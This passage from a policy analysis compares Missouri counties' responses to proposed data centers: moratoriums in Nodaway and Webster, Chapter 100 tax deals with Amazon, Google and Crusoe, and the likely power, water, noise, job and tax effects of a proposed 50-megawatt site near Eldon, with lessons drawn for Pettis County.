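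The moratorium could also affect other developers. Nancy Zeliff of Nodaway Says No said in August that two more had contacted the county's economic development office, KXCV (2026) reported. She also said the group would run a candidate, Scott Wilson, for presiding commissioner in November. The winner takes office on 1 January, three weeks before the moratorium expires, and could vote that month on whether to extend it.

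### Webster County's broader moratorium

In Webster County, Trent Overhue was already building a data center near Rifle Range Road when residents asked the county to intervene. An online petition, *Stop any data centers from being built in Webster County, MO*, collected 1,811 signatures for a moratorium. After a public meeting on 11 May, the county told residents that the commissioners had contacted state and federal agencies and other counties. The commissioners planned to visit a data center in McDonald County on 18 May and were considering hiring outside lawyers to research whether a moratorium would be legal.

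The moratorium the commissioners adopted came too late to affect Overhue's data center, the project the petitioners were worried about. In a statement of 16 June, the commissioners said that they did not intend to use the moratorium against the project and had only limited authority over it because it was already under construction. Courts often protect an owner who has spent money on a building that was lawful when work began. Overhue could also argue that he had never needed the county's permission, because the county has no zoning.

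The pause covers future data centers, solar farms, wind farms and battery storage in the unincorporated area. The commissioners listed one set of concerns for all four kinds of project, including emergency response, storm water, noise, water and electricity use, and effects on neighbors. Without zoning, the county had no general system for reviewing any of these developments, so it made some sense to study them together. A battery fire, for example, would concern a rural fire department whether or not the battery served a data center.

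Webster County's moratorium covers more solar farms than Nodaway County's. It applies even to those that sell all their power to the grid, while Nodaway County's applies only to those that serve a data center. The disadvantage is that the Webster commissioners gave themselves four industries to study in the same six months, and landowners hoping to lease fields for solar panels have to wait because of a dispute that began over a data center.

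The commissioners seemed uneasy about restricting landowners. They called owning and using private property "a fundamental constitutional right" and promised to act "with the least intrusion necessary". They also weighed residents' concerns about health, safety and infrastructure, and tried to satisfy both sides by making the pause short and leaving the existing project alone. Before adopting permanent rules, they would consider whether any were lawful, practical and in the county's interest, so the study could end without new rules.

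The six-month moratorium runs from 16 June to 16 December 2026. It is unclear whether the commissioners will extend it, or what they have learned since adopting it. If it expires without new rules, the next developer will be in much the same position as Overhue was. If the commissioners extend it for another six months, they will need to explain why the first six were not enough.

They also have to consider the risk of a lawsuit. By early October, Overhue and his companies were involved in four suits in four counties, according to *Contentions over data center development prompt suits across the Ozarks* (Drew, 2026). In one of them, Overhue sued a candidate for Webster County presiding commissioner for defamation (Marshfield Mail, *Digital Infrastructure Developer Sues Webster County Candidate*, 2026). That suit does not test the moratorium, but it may make local politicians more cautious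 about what they say.

In neighboring Greene County, a company tied to Overhue sued over the county's moratorium, arguing that it was harming the company's business and suggesting that it was illegal. The court denied an injunction against the moratorium, according to *Injunction denied in Springfield data center moratorium case* (Drew, 2026). The ruling is encouraging for counties, but denying an injunction does not usually settle whether a moratorium is lawful. Greene County also has planning and zoning, which gives it a firmer legal basis than Webster or Nodaway County has.

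### How Pettis County's moratorium differs

| | Pettis County | Nodaway County | Webster County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | No end date | Six months, with an extension of up to six more | Six months |
| Scope | Data center development | Data centers above a set size, and facilities that serve them | Future data centers, solar, wind and battery projects |
| What prompted it | Unclear | A proposed $6.3 billion project | A data center under construction |
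| Task during the pause | An economic study, an environmental study, or both | Research effects, consider rules and negotiate with developers | Study effects and decide whether rules are lawful and needed |

The Nodaway and Webster moratoriums can expire even if no one has finished a study. The Pettis commissioners could avoid that, as well as an indefinite wait, by ordering a study with a deadline and requiring a public vote if they need more time.

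The Pettis commissioners would also benefit from copying Nodaway County's definition, perhaps with higher thresholds, and its exemption for construction already under way. They should be more careful about copying its treatment of substations and power lines, which Nucor's steel mill and other local industries also need.

The Nodaway commissioners have a specific proposal to examine, so they can ask why the company wants 100,000 gallons of water a day or require a new sound study that includes the power plant. If Pettis County has no developer, its consultants will have to assume a size, a cooling system and a source of power, and their results will depend heavily on those assumptions. But the Pettis commissioners could write rules before a company had bought land or started building, an opportunity Webster County missed with the data center near Rifle Range Road.

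## Callaway and Montgomery counties, which made agreements with developers

Montgomery and Callaway, neighboring counties along Interstate 70 between Columbia and St. Louis, negotiated with data center companies instead of stopping them. Montgomery County's commissioners approved tax breaks for Amazon in January 2026 and for Google in June. Callaway County's commissioners approved one for Crusoe, an AI infrastructure company based in Denver, on 1 December, less than seven weeks after Pettis County passed its moratorium. All three companies got their tax breaks through Chapter 100 agreements.

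### How a Chapter 100 agreement works

Local governments in Missouri tax real property, which is land and buildings, and personal property, which includes vehicles, machinery and computers. The servers in a large data center can be worth several times as much as the buildings. A Chapter 100 agreement can excuse a company from much of the tax on its servers.

The law is not specific to data centers. According to the City of Moberly's *Plan for an Industrial Development Project and Cost/Benefit Analysis*, Moberly intended to use it to issue up to $38 million in bonds for a company that makes bakery mix. Google's agreement is far larger but works in much the same way, as ABC 17 News' *Montgomery County Commissioner defends Google data center amid pushback, concerns* (2026) explained:

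1. The county publishes a plan with a cost-benefit analysis, which estimates how much tax the company would pay and how much the county would excuse. The commissioners hold a hearing and vote.
2. The county issues industrial revenue bonds to pay for the company's equipment. The limit for Google is $100 billion.
3. The county takes title to the equipment. Property that a county owns is exempt from property tax, which is the purpose of the arrangement.
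4. The county leases the equipment back to the company, whose rent covers the debt on the bonds. Taxpayers do not repay any of it.
5. The company makes payments in lieu of taxes, usually a percentage of what it would otherwise owe, and the money goes to schools and other local bodies.
6. When the lease ends, the company usually buys the equipment back for a token sum and starts paying the normal tax.

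The $100 billion bond limit far exceeds the county's annual budget of about $11 million, a figure from a newspaper story syndicated by ArcaMax, but the county is not lending Google any money. In deals like this, the company often buys the bonds itself, so the money it pays comes back to it, and the bonds serve mainly to put the equipment in the county's name. The public's potential loss is the excused tax.

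Missouri also exempts data centers from sales tax under a separate law, section 144.810 of the Missouri Revised Statutes (*Data storage centers, exemption from sales and use tax*, 2020). The Missouri Budget Project, which criticizes the exemption, says a new data center can avoid all state and local sales tax for up to 15 years. To qualify, the company must invest at least $25 million and create ten jobs that pay at least 150 percent of the county's average wage. The exemption covers construction materials, computers, machinery and utilities.

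When the program began in 2015, the state estimated that it would cost a little over $1 million. But Missouri's sales tax is 4.225 percent before local taxes, so the state forgoes about $42 million on every $1 billion of servers, and Google plans to buy tens of billions of dollars' worth. Similar incentives in Georgia cost its county and city governments an estimated $1.1 billion in sales tax in 2026, according to Fulton County (2026), which includes most of Atlanta.

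The state grants the sales tax exemption, so a county cannot withhold it to get better terms from a company. It can only ask the company for other payments to make up for the local sales tax the county loses.

### Amazon and Google in Montgomery County

Montgomery County used a $5 million grant of federal pandemic recovery money to prepare an industrial site for a large employer. The site is along the interstate near New Florence, a town of fewer than 700 people. Quinn (2026) reported in *Google data center plan raises tax, transparency questions in rural Missouri* that Amazon and Google are now building on nearly 2,000 acres there.

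Amazon, the first developer, plans four to 17 buildings north of the interstate and would invest at least $8.5 billion, KBIA (2025) reported. On 8 December 2025, hundreds of people voiced concerns about data centers at a gathering in an elementary school. Later that month, the commissioners approved a framework for Amazon's tax breaks after a standing-room-only hearing, according to ABC 17 News (2025). They unanimously gave final approval in January (ABC 17 News' *Montgomery County Commission approves tax breaks for Amazon data center*).

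Governor Kehoe announced Google's $15 billion project on 20 May 2026. The campus would have two buildings on about 934 acres south of the interstate, according to Area Development's *Google Plans Montgomery County, Missouri, Data Center Operations* (2026). KBIA's *Missouri governor and Google announce $15 billion data center in Montgomery County* (2026) described residents' reaction to the two developments as mixed.

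KBIA's *Montgomery County approves a tax incentive package for Google data center* (2026) reported that the county's cost-benefit analysis allowed for far more than the $15 billion, with as much as $87.5 billion in equipment plus $13.4 billion in buildings and other real property. On 8 June, with Google's site already under construction, the commissioners approved the tax breaks 3–0. Presiding Commissioner Ryan Poston confirmed the count to Shiner in *Montgomery County Commission approves tax breaks for Google’s data center* (2026).

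A residents' group called Preserve Montgomery County opposes the plans. It sued in February, alleging that county officials had violated the Sunshine Law, Missouri's open-meetings and open-records law. The case was still pending when the commissioners voted on Google's project. At a meeting the group hosted on 6 May, residents demanded to know why the county had never put the matter to a public vote. "That's not how this works," Poston replied, according to Quinn. According to the county's website, residents have a voice through elections and public comment but do not vote directly on each project.

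### What Google would pay, and what it would owe in full

Google pays the full personal property tax in 2027, about $7.37 million on its early equipment. From 2028 to 2052 it pays most local bodies 30 percent of what it would otherwise owe, but it pays the ambulance district and the New Florence fire district the full amount. It pays the full tax on its land and buildings throughout.

Over those 25 years, the county would excuse between $1.62 billion and $2.19 billion of the tax, and Google would pay between $1.05 billion and $1.42 billion in place of the tax. Google would therefore pay about 39 percent of the full tax, which would be between $2.67 billion and $3.61 billion.

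Google pays more than 30 percent of the personal property tax because it pays the ambulance and fire districts in full. Judging from the totals, these districts are due about $13 of every $100 in tax. Google pays that $13 plus 30 percent of the other $87, for a total of about $39, and the county excuses the remaining $61.

The Montgomery County R-2 school district bears the largest share of the loss. KBIA reported that it would receive between $551 million and $744 million. If that is 30 percent of the full amount, the district would forgo between $1.3 billion and $1.7 billion. Even the lower figure KBIA reported averages $22 million a year, which is more than the local schools' current budget of about $16 million.

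Amazon negotiated a lower percentage but on a much smaller amount of equipment:

| Personal property tax, 2028–2052 | Google, low estimate | Google, high estimate | Amazon, smallest plan | Amazon, largest plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owed in full | $2.67 billion | $3.61 billion | $319 million | $1.29 billion |
| Excused | $1.62 billion | $2.19 billion | $244 million | $982 million |
| Paid instead | $1.05 billion | $1.42 billion | $75 million | $309 million |
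| Share paid | 39% | 39% | 24% | 24% |

ABC 17 News has given two accounts of Amazon's payment schedule. In December, it reported that Amazon would pay $3 million a year from 2028 to 2032. In May, it reported that Amazon would pay in full for the first years, then 5 percent for a decade and 25 percent after that. Full payment at the start fits the totals better, because small fixed payments followed by 5 percent and then 25 percent would be unlikely to average 24 percent.

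Amazon would also pay the full tax on its real property, $327 million to $1.554 billion. Quinn wrote that the company would pay less than half of the taxes it would owe without the deal. That is true of the personal property tax, but Amazon would pay a little over 60 percent of the two taxes combined.

All of these are projections that depend on how many servers the companies install and how often they replace them. Google's payments are a percentage of the tax due, so if it buys less equipment than it expects, the schools will receive less.

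### Crusoe in Callaway County

Crusoe builds data centers and sells computing capacity to other companies. Meta has contracted to buy capacity from Crusoe at Warrenton, east of Montgomery County, and at a site in Texas, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Strikes New AI Computing Deals With Data Center Firm Crusoe* (2026).

Residents of Callaway County heard in June that Crusoe might build an 800,000-square-foot data center in the north of the county (Swaino (2026), in *Data center proposed in northern Callaway County*). Christopher Scott, the commissioner for the county's western district, said it would be a private land transaction and that the exact location was not his to share. Because the county had no zoning, the commissioners could not veto the project, but they could decide whether to lower Crusoe's tax bill, and on what terms.

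On 14 July, Crusoe and the Callaway County Chamber of Commerce held an open house in Kingdom City (Kaminski, 2026, *AI infrastructure company unveils plans for Callaway County data center*). The day before, Graves (2026) reported in *Leon County commissioners reject initial tax break application* that Leon County, Texas, had turned down Crusoe's first request for a tax break. Governor Kehoe supported the Callaway County project, which became an issue in the race for presiding commissioner, as did whether to adopt zoning (Andre, 2026, *Callaway County commissioner candidates weigh in on possible planning and zoning changes*).

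Protect Callaway County, a local group, held a forum on Monday 30 November where residents could question the commissioners about their agreements with Crusoe. A volunteer collected the questions on cards, according to Berlin (2026), in *'The wild, wild west'*. The commissioners approved the Chapter 100 agreement the next day.

Under its agreement with Callaway County, Crusoe will make payments toward healthcare, law enforcement, utilities and other public services instead of paying personal property tax (Higgins, 2026, *Callaway County approves tax break for potential data center*). The county settled these terms before knowing whether the company will build the data center.

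### Tax revenue and the price of getting it

Supporters' best argument is the revenue. Under Amazon's smallest plan, the company would pay about $402 million over 25 years in property taxes and payments in lieu of taxes, or $16 million a year. The Missouri Times put the annual average at more than $15 million. That exceeds the county's whole budget, although most of it would go to schools and other local bodies. Dave Teeter, a Montgomery County commissioner and retired educator, said other employers there did not generate tax revenue "anywhere close" to what data centers could.

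State Representative Jeff Myers, a Republican who represents Montgomery County, suggested that schools and fire departments could cut their levies on residents' personal property. "If your budget doubles overnight, you don't need my tax dollars anymore," he told Quinn. The agreements do not require these cuts, so they would depend on later decisions by school and fire boards.

Opponents object to the tax revenue the county gives up. Avery Frank, a policy analyst at the Show-Me Institute, a free-market research group in St. Louis, shares that concern, though he does not oppose data centers. He told ABC 17 News that tax revenue is the main benefit a community gets from a data center, and that a community that gives it up is left with little besides a large building and angry neighbors.

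The usual reply is that a company would build elsewhere without the tax break, and that 39 percent of a large sum is better than nothing. This is hard to test because companies benefit from saying they need the money. According to Fulton County, developers in Georgia have indicated that local tax incentives do not decide where they build. Google's contractors were already at work before Montgomery County voted. Google may have been confident of the result, but a company can't threaten to leave as credibly once it has started building.

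Poston gave a more specific answer, saying the commissioners had persuaded Google to pay all of its real estate tax in exchange for the 70 percent reduction on equipment. The site lies in an enhanced enterprise zone, where companies could have received a full abatement of real estate tax. "You give a little over here to gain a lot over here," he said.

Amazon's figures partly support this. The company will pay more tax on its real property than the county is excusing on its equipment, so a full real estate abatement would have cost local bodies more, if Amazon could have kept it for all 25 years. The trade is less clearly good with Google, whose equipment could be worth more than six times as much as its buildings.

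### Jobs

Kehoe said Google's data center should create more than 2,000 construction jobs lasting two to three years and about 200 permanent jobs. Poston said there would be 300 permanent jobs. The tax agreement requires only 75 per building, or 150 for the two buildings. The county is excusing at least $5 million in tax per permanent job if there are 300, and at least $10 million if there are 150.

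Poston argued that a small workforce is an advantage. A car plant or beef processing plant with four or five thousand workers would strain roads and public services, he said, while a data center pays a lot of tax and needs little. Local firms could also get work in security, landscaping and maintenance. His argument is a fair defense of the deal as a source of revenue, but he concedes most of what opponents say about jobs. Myers did too when he said most of his constituents would still need to commute east for work.

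Construction unions value the temporary jobs more, since their members move from one project to the next. Google is supporting a training center in High Hill that expects to train more than 2,300 laborers over two years. Hills reported that when St. Louis was adding rules for data centers, Tim Green, who leads a partnership between an electricians' union and electrical contractors, accepted the need for guardrails but asked officials not to "push an industry away".

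### Secrecy

Much of the anger in Montgomery County is about how the commissioners negotiated. Each signed a nondisclosure agreement in July 2025. Poston said that the agreements concerned the relocation of a road and protected the identities of landowners, and that the commissioners "never signed a nondisclosure with Amazon or Google". He also said that they talked openly about the data centers as soon as they learned which companies were involved.

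Even if Poston is right, residents could still have been unaware of which companies were involved, because the developers also withheld names. *Montgomery County*, a project page from the developer Related Digital, describes a 934-acre campus there for "an American technology company". The acreage matches that of Google's project. Google applied for the tax breaks in the name of an affiliate, Kinetic Site Ventures LLC.

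Developers seek confidentiality because landowners raise their prices when they know that Google is buying, and because rivals can learn where a company plans to expand. These reasons are strongest before the company has secured its land. They do not justify making the public wait for the tax terms, which the county has to calculate and publish anyway. Montgomery County released Google's cost-benefit analysis in late May and scheduled the hearing on it for 8 June, the day the commissioners voted. Residents therefore had at most about two and a half weeks to study a 25-year agreement.

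### Terms a county can get by negotiating

In its agreement with Google, Montgomery County obtained full funding for ambulances and firefighters, a minimum number of jobs, and annual payments to surrounding communities. One of those communities, High Hill, has a budget of perhaps $175,000 a year and cannot afford to repair its water tower.

Reports disagree on the size of those community payments, which is a reason to read the contract before praising it. Quinn put the total at $10 million a year for 20 years, while ABC 17 News reported $5 million a year once the data center is complete. In both accounts, 80 percent goes to countywide needs and most of the rest goes to nearby towns and schools in shares of 5 percent.

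Amazon promised more than $7 million in community contributions, including $3 million for emergency dispatch, according to the Missouri Department of Economic Development's *Amazon Investing $10 Billion in Montgomery County*. That is less than 3 percent of the tax Amazon would be excused from paying even under its smallest plan. The commissioners could have raised more by reducing the abatement slightly, though that money would have arrived over 25 years and gone mostly to schools.

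### What Pettis County might forgo or avoid

Pettis County could lose, at most, a project on the scale of Amazon's or Google's and the tens of millions of dollars a year it would provide for schools and roads. That loss is speculative because no developer has publicly proposed a data center there, and the county lacks the kind of large, prepared site beside an interstate that attracted two to Montgomery County. A short moratorium might only postpone the revenue, but a long one could send a company to Callaway County, where the commissioners have already shown they will negotiate.

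The moratorium also gives the Pettis commissioners time to learn from other counties' contracts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground*, a guide for local governments, analyzes agreements that other communities have signed. If a developer came to Pettis County, the commissioners could ask for the 39 percent in Google's agreement instead of the 24 percent in Amazon's, or refuse to excuse any tax.

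In the meantime, the Pettis commissioners avoid committing the county for decades before they understand the costs. Montgomery County's agreements run until 2052, so commissioners elected in the 2030s will have to honor them. The Pettis commissioners also avoid a fight with their own voters. In April, voters in Festus, south of St. Louis, ousted four city council members after the council approved a data center. In another recent vote, almost 70 percent of voters in a Missouri city voted to recall a council member who had supported tax breaks for a data center, according to Tom's Hardware's *Almost 70% of voters in Missouri city vote to recall council member*.

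If Pettis County cannot enforce its moratorium on private land, a company could build without an agreement. It would owe the full property tax, so the schools would receive more than under terms like Montgomery County's. But without a contract, the county would have no negotiated limits on noise or water use and no promised payments for the ambulance service. The company could still claim the state's sales tax exemption.

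## What the studies would measure, using a proposal in Miller County

Kratos Data Centers has proposed a data center northwest of Eldon, in Miller County, where the Pettis moratorium does not apply. The project is a useful example because there are published figures for its power, water, noise, jobs and taxes, and no developer has publicly proposed a data center in Pettis County. Its size is also realistic for a rural area, since Kratos specializes in projects of 20 to 50 megawatts.

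In late September 2026 Zander Steele, chief executive of Kratos, asked Matt Davis, president of the Eldon Development Corporation, about possible sites, according to The Lake Sun's *Data center proposed near Eldon* (2026). Kratos asked about 50 acres between two electrical substations. Nearly all the figures come from Steele, who wants to build the data center, and Davis, whose organization promotes the area to businesses. When Carol Newton, an Eldon resident, asked the Miller County commissioners on 18 November whether anyone had independently studied the project's costs, its noise, or its effects on wells, livestock and property values, they said no, The Lake Sun reported.

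### Power and water in household terms

The data center would need 50 megawatts. At full load all year (8,760 hours), it would use 438,000 megawatt-hours. The average Missouri home used 1,001 kilowatt-hours a month in 2024, or about 12 megawatt-hours a year, according to the federal Energy Information Administration's *2024 Average Monthly Bill*. The data center would therefore use as much electricity as about 36,500 homes, which is about 2.2 times the 16,588 households Pettis County had at the 2020 census.

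Full load is an upper limit, because operators keep some capacity in reserve. But even at half load, the data center would use as much electricity as about 18,200 homes, more than there are in Pettis County.

The 50-megawatt Eldon project is small by industry standards. *Missouri's data center power demand is set to grow 20-fold* (Higginbotham and Sergent, 2026) reported that 50 planned data centers would raise the state's data center power demand from about 340 megawatts to more than 7,400. The Eldon project would equal about 15 percent of the current total but less than 1 percent of the planned increase.

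Kratos says the data center would need at most 10,000 gallons of water a day. Missourians each use an average of 89 gallons a day at home, according to the US Geological Survey's *Domestic water withdrawals and deliveries, 2015*. The data center's maximum would therefore supply about 112 people, or 43 households of the average Pettis County size, which is about 0.3 percent of the county's households.

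### Household electricity bills

Researchers disagree about whether data centers raise other customers' bills, partly because a big new customer has two opposite effects. It helps pay for the power plants and lines a utility already has, but it may also make the utility build more or buy power from more expensive plants.

A hypothetical utility sells 1 million megawatt-hours a year and has $80 million in annual fixed costs, which it spreads evenly at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data center buys another 438,000 megawatt-hours a year and the utility builds nothing new, the fixed cost falls to about 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the utility has to spend another $50 million a year on plants and lines, the fixed cost rises to about 9 cents. Other customers break even when the extra spending is about $35 million a year. An economic study would need the real utility's figures.

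Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, found that data centers had lowered residential electricity prices in the United States between 2015 and 2024. Two of the three work for the Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit that utilities largely fund. Comparing states with many and few data centers could mislead, because developers may choose states where power is already cheap. The researchers therefore needed what economists call an instrumental variable, something that attracts data centers to a state but does not otherwise affect its electricity prices.

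The researchers chose the miles of highway planned for each state in the 1947 federal interstate plan. Companies later laid much of the country's fiber-optic cable along the interstates, and data centers need fast fiber connections. After controlling for each state's population and economy, they estimated that a 10 percent increase in data center capacity lowered residential prices by about 0.4 percent. On that estimate, adding the Eldon project to Missouri's current 340 megawatts would save the average household about 75 cents a month.

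That saving is only an illustration, and the estimate has weaknesses. The statistical link between the highway plan and data centers is slightly weaker than economists usually want, though a test designed for weak links ruled out a price increase. Prices can also rise for one small utility's customers even if the state average does not. Watten and colleagues warn that the effect could reverse if shortages of turbines and transformers make new capacity expensive, or if a data center closes early and leaves other customers to pay for what the utility built.

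*Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a report by the energy consultancy E3, cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average rise in electricity rates in some US counties after their first data center arrived. E3 thought firm conclusions would require more research.

Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modeled what would happen if developers built all 371 data center projects announced in Texas, a total of 38.9 gigawatts, by 2030. They used the model to determine which power plants and lines would be added, calculate wholesale prices from May to October, and estimate how much of the cost would reach households. In the main case, residential costs rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour. For a home with average electricity use for Missouri, that would be about $16 a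 month.

About 68 percent of the increase came from higher wholesale prices and the rest from charges for new transmission. The increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents across five years of weather data. It fell to 0.92 cents when the model allowed new gas plants beside the data centers.

Scale explains only part of the disagreement. Watten and colleagues studied the addition of 21.3 gigawatts across the contiguous United States over ten years, while Zhou and colleagues added almost twice as much to Texas alone. Developers also rarely build everything they announce. But adding just a quarter of the Texas load still raised the wholesale part of the cost by 0.67 cents, compared with 1.12 cents for the full load.

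Texas and Missouri also have different electricity markets. Texas retailers buy power in a wholesale market where prices can jump when supply is short. Missouri's large utilities own many of their power plants and charge regulated rates, so a rise in wholesale prices affects their customers less directly. The Texas figure is therefore a poor forecast for Missouri, but it is a good reason to ask about more than the cost of connecting a data center.

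Steele has promised that Kratos would pay for all the electrical upgrades so that residents' bills would not rise. That would cover the connection but not any rise in the price of power, which caused most of the increase in the Texas model. Davis said that utilities had confirmed the grid had enough capacity, and that Central Electric Power Cooperative, which would supply the site, was already planning a 30-acre expansion of its substation. A study should obtain the utilities' assessments and find out how much of that expansion would serve the data center.

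### Special rates for very large customers

A utility takes a risk when it builds for one very large customer. A power plant lasts for decades, but a data center company could leave after five years or use much less power than it ordered. The utility would then try to recover the cost from its other customers.

The conditions of Evergy's rate for new customers above 75 megawatts address this risk. Because the customer pays for its own connection, households do not pay for a substation they do not need. The long-term contract gives the utility more time to recover its investment. Under the minimum monthly bill, a company that reserved 100 megawatts but used only 40 would still pay for much of what it reserved.

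Missouri lawmakers supported this approach with a 2025 law that raises rates for very large users, as Bottar reported in *As people protest data centers across the Heartland*. The state's Public Service Commission reviews the rates of utilities such as Evergy and Ameren and can check whether large customers pay their share.

These rates do not remove every risk. If a new power plant costs more than the utility's old ones and the utility charges everyone based on the average cost, households pay for part of the difference. A minimum bill also offers little protection if the company that owes it goes bankrupt without having put up a deposit or another guarantee.

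Evergy's rate would not apply to the Eldon project, both because the project is too small and because a cooperative would supply its power. The Public Service Commission does not set cooperatives' rates. Protection for the cooperative's members would depend on its contract with Kratos, which a county has no general right to see. Much of rural Pettis County also gets its power from a cooperative, so a study there would have to examine Evergy's rules and the cooperative's separately.

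### Water

The cooling system largely determines how much water a data center uses. Evaporating a gallon of water removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat. A 50-megawatt data center that removed all its heat this way would evaporate roughly 470,000 gallons a day, which is 47 times what Kratos says it would need and as much as about 5,300 Missourians use at home.

Kratos plans a closed-loop cooling system, as does Scale Microgrids in Nodaway County. Such a system usually releases heat through fans and chillers, which saves water but generally uses more electricity and can make more noise. In Kansas City, another data center company, Edged, uses a cooling system that consumes no water. Edged expects each of its sites to save nearly 95 million gallons a year, or about 260,000 gallons a day, compared with a conventional site, according to the Missouri Department of Economic Development's press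 release *Edged Data Centers opens new data center in Kansas City*. That estimate depends on what counts as conventional.

Thirty employees would account for only about 2,700 of the 10,000 gallons a day at Eldon, even if each used as much water at work as the average Missourian does at home. The rest might be for humidifying the air, topping up the pipes or cooling on very hot days, or it might be a margin. Each possibility has different consequences in a drought, when a daily maximum matters more than an annual average.

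When Newton asked the Miller County commissioners where the water would come from and what would happen to residential wells, they referred her to the Missouri Department of Natural Resources. The department may not have the answer, because Missouri generally does not require a permit to pump groundwater. The state requires users to register if they can pump 100,000 gallons a day, ten times the Eldon maximum. If the data center drilled its own well, a hydrologist could pump a test well and measure whether the water level fell in neighboring wells. If it used a public supply, the study would need to compare the data center's demand with the system's spare capacity.

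Closed loops also contain chemicals that prevent corrosion and freezing. Davis said the system would not release water onto the ground or into streams. A study should identify which chemicals the company would use, how it would detect a leak, and where it would send the liquid when it drained the pipes.

The largest use of water may be at the power plants that supply the data center. A coal or nuclear plant with cooling towers typically evaporates more than half a gallon for each kilowatt-hour it generates. If such plants supplied all the power for a 50-megawatt data center, they could evaporate more than 600,000 gallons a day to run it. A county might reasonably leave this water out of its study, since it would come from another county's river or lake, but the county should disclose the omission.

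### Noise and generator exhaust

Kratos says the data center would make less than 60 decibels of continuous noise at the property line, about the volume of a normal conversation. Data centers run all night, and noise regulators often use a day-night average that adds 10 decibels to noise after 10 p.m. On that scale, a constant 60 decibels counts as about 66. The federal housing department generally treats anything above 65 as a problem for new housing that it supports.

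In open country, noise from a single source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. If the level were 60 decibels at 200 feet from the fans, it would be about 48 at 800 feet and 42 at 1,600 feet. A quiet rural night may be between 30 and 40 decibels, so residents could still hear the fans at that distance.

The rule is less reliable for long rows of fans, over hills, and on calm nights when cool air near the ground carries sound farther. The usual decibel scale gives little weight to low-pitched hum, which passes through walls more easily. A good study would record the existing sound at nearby homes by day and night, model the equipment at full load, and report low frequencies separately. It would also include the generators. Billy Mires, a rancher, said the sound study for the Nodaway County project left them out.

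Kratos would use generators only for backup, and Davis said it would limit routine tests to daytime on weekdays. Federal rules let emergency generators run for up to 100 hours a year for maintenance and testing, with no limit during emergencies. If diesel generators with a combined output of 50 megawatts ran at full load for 100 hours, they could emit about 32 metric tons of nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel at the federal limit for large emergency engines. With the cleaner equipment that regulators require for large generators in regular use, they would emit about 3.4 metric tons of nitrogen oxides.

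Both are high estimates for routine tests, because operators usually test generators for less time and at lower loads. The comparison shows how much emissions depend on the equipment. Weather and exhaust stack height determine how much of the pollution reaches a house. Air modeling can estimate that amount, but only after the developer has chosen the generators and their locations.

The studies need to assess on-site power plants separately from backup generators. The gas plant at White Cloud Acres, in Nodaway County, would generate up to 600 megawatts as a main source of power. A study that assumed only a few hours of generator tests a month would be almost no help to the Pettis commissioners in evaluating a proposal like that.

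### Jobs

Steele expects the Eldon data center to employ 25 to 30 people full time at an average salary of more than $75,000. A payroll of about $2 million a year would be welcome in a small town but modest compared with $1 billion of equipment. Construction would take eight to twelve months and bring hundreds of workers to the area.

Consultants often add indirect jobs at suppliers, shops and restaurants, using a model of how money moves through a local economy. The result depends on the multiplier they use. If each permanent job supports another 0.3 jobs nearby, 30 permanent jobs bring the total to 39. If each supports one more job, the total is 60. The larger figure is hard to believe in a small rural county, because the servers, which are the most expensive purchases, would come from elsewhere.

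An economic study should report permanent on-site jobs separately from indirect and construction jobs. It should also estimate how many workers would live in the county, because specialist electricians may drive in from Kansas City or St. Louis, stay in hotels for a few months and spend most of their wages at home.

The study should then consider what would happen without the data center. Fifty acres of farmland support very few jobs, so building on them would eliminate few. Electrical capacity may be harder to replace. If a data center took the last 50 megawatts available near Sedalia, a factory that could employ many more people with the same power might have to wait to expand until the utility built more capacity.

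### Local tax revenue

Unlike the companies that made agreements with Callaway and Montgomery counties, Kratos is not seeking a property tax abatement. Davis projected that the data center would generate more than $30 million in local property taxes over its first five years. The eight local bodies for which The Lake Sun gave figures would receive about $29.7 million:

| Local body | Projected revenue over five years ($ million) |
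|---|---|
| Eldon schools | 22.38 |
| Moreau fire district | 3.24 |
| County roads and bridges | 1.10 |
| Libraries | 0.75 |
| County health department | 0.72 |
| Nursing homes | 0.68 |
| Services for people with developmental disabilities | 0.50 |
| Services for senior citizens | 0.29 |

The projection assumes that Kratos installs about $1 billion of computing equipment, that the county taxes a third of its value, and that the equipment depreciates over five years. It also assumes that the company replaces all of it in year six.

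The revenue would fall quickly, so an average of $6 million a year would be misleading. Missouri's standard schedule values equipment of this kind at 85 percent of its original cost in the first year and 10 percent in the fifth. The projected total fits that schedule at a combined tax rate of about $4 per $100 of assessed value. On these assumptions, the eight bodies would receive about $11.4 million in the first year and $1.3 million in the fifth. The schools' share would fall from about $8.6 million to $1 million.

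Revenue would jump again if Kratos then replaced the equipment, but would stay low if it kept the old servers for another two years. A school board could sensibly spend the early money on a new roof, but using it to hire teachers would be risky.

The same pattern makes it harder to promise lower taxes. The Show-Me Institute's *Data Centers Can Bring Their Own Tax Cuts* argues that data centers add so much taxable value in rural areas that everyone there should get a substantial property tax cut. Davis claimed only that school and fire boards would be free to lower their rates. A board that cut its rate to match the first year's revenue could be short of money by the fourth year.

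The county government would receive little tax revenue. The Miller County commissioners said that the county itself collects only one property tax, for roads and bridges, and that the rest of its tax revenue comes from sales tax. The road fund would receive an average of $220,000 a year over five years. Kratos could also use the state's sales tax exemption, and the county would still have to provide law enforcement and maintain roads.

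The Pettis County study could calculate the revenue from $1 billion of equipment in each school district, since tax rates differ. It should also check whether the extra property value would affect state aid to the schools. ABC 17 News reported that Montgomery County's cost-benefit analysis for Google shows a range, which makes it a useful model, but the Pettis County study should also show each year separately.

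A data center built in one county could still harm its neighbors. Kate Stoll of the American Association for the Advancement of Science told Bottar that when one county's commissioners tried to slow down a proposal, the developers signed a deal with the county next door. The first county got "the externalities without the benefits," she said. Cooperatives across Missouri share power plants, so some effects of a data center near Eldon could reach electricity customers in Pettis County, which would receive none of the property tax.

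### Nearby property values

Residents worry that a data center will make their homes harder to sell. The best way to test this is to compare home sales near a data center with sales of similar homes farther away, both before and after the project is announced. Comparing only the prices after the announcement could be misleading, because developers often choose land beside power lines or highways, where homes may already be cheaper.

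A data center's effect on home prices is hard to measure in a rural county, because only a few homes near a site may sell in a year and one unusual farmhouse could change the average. Researchers could combine sales from several counties, but the places would have to be comparable. In a fast-growing suburb, strong demand for housing could hide the effect of a data center that would lower prices in the countryside.

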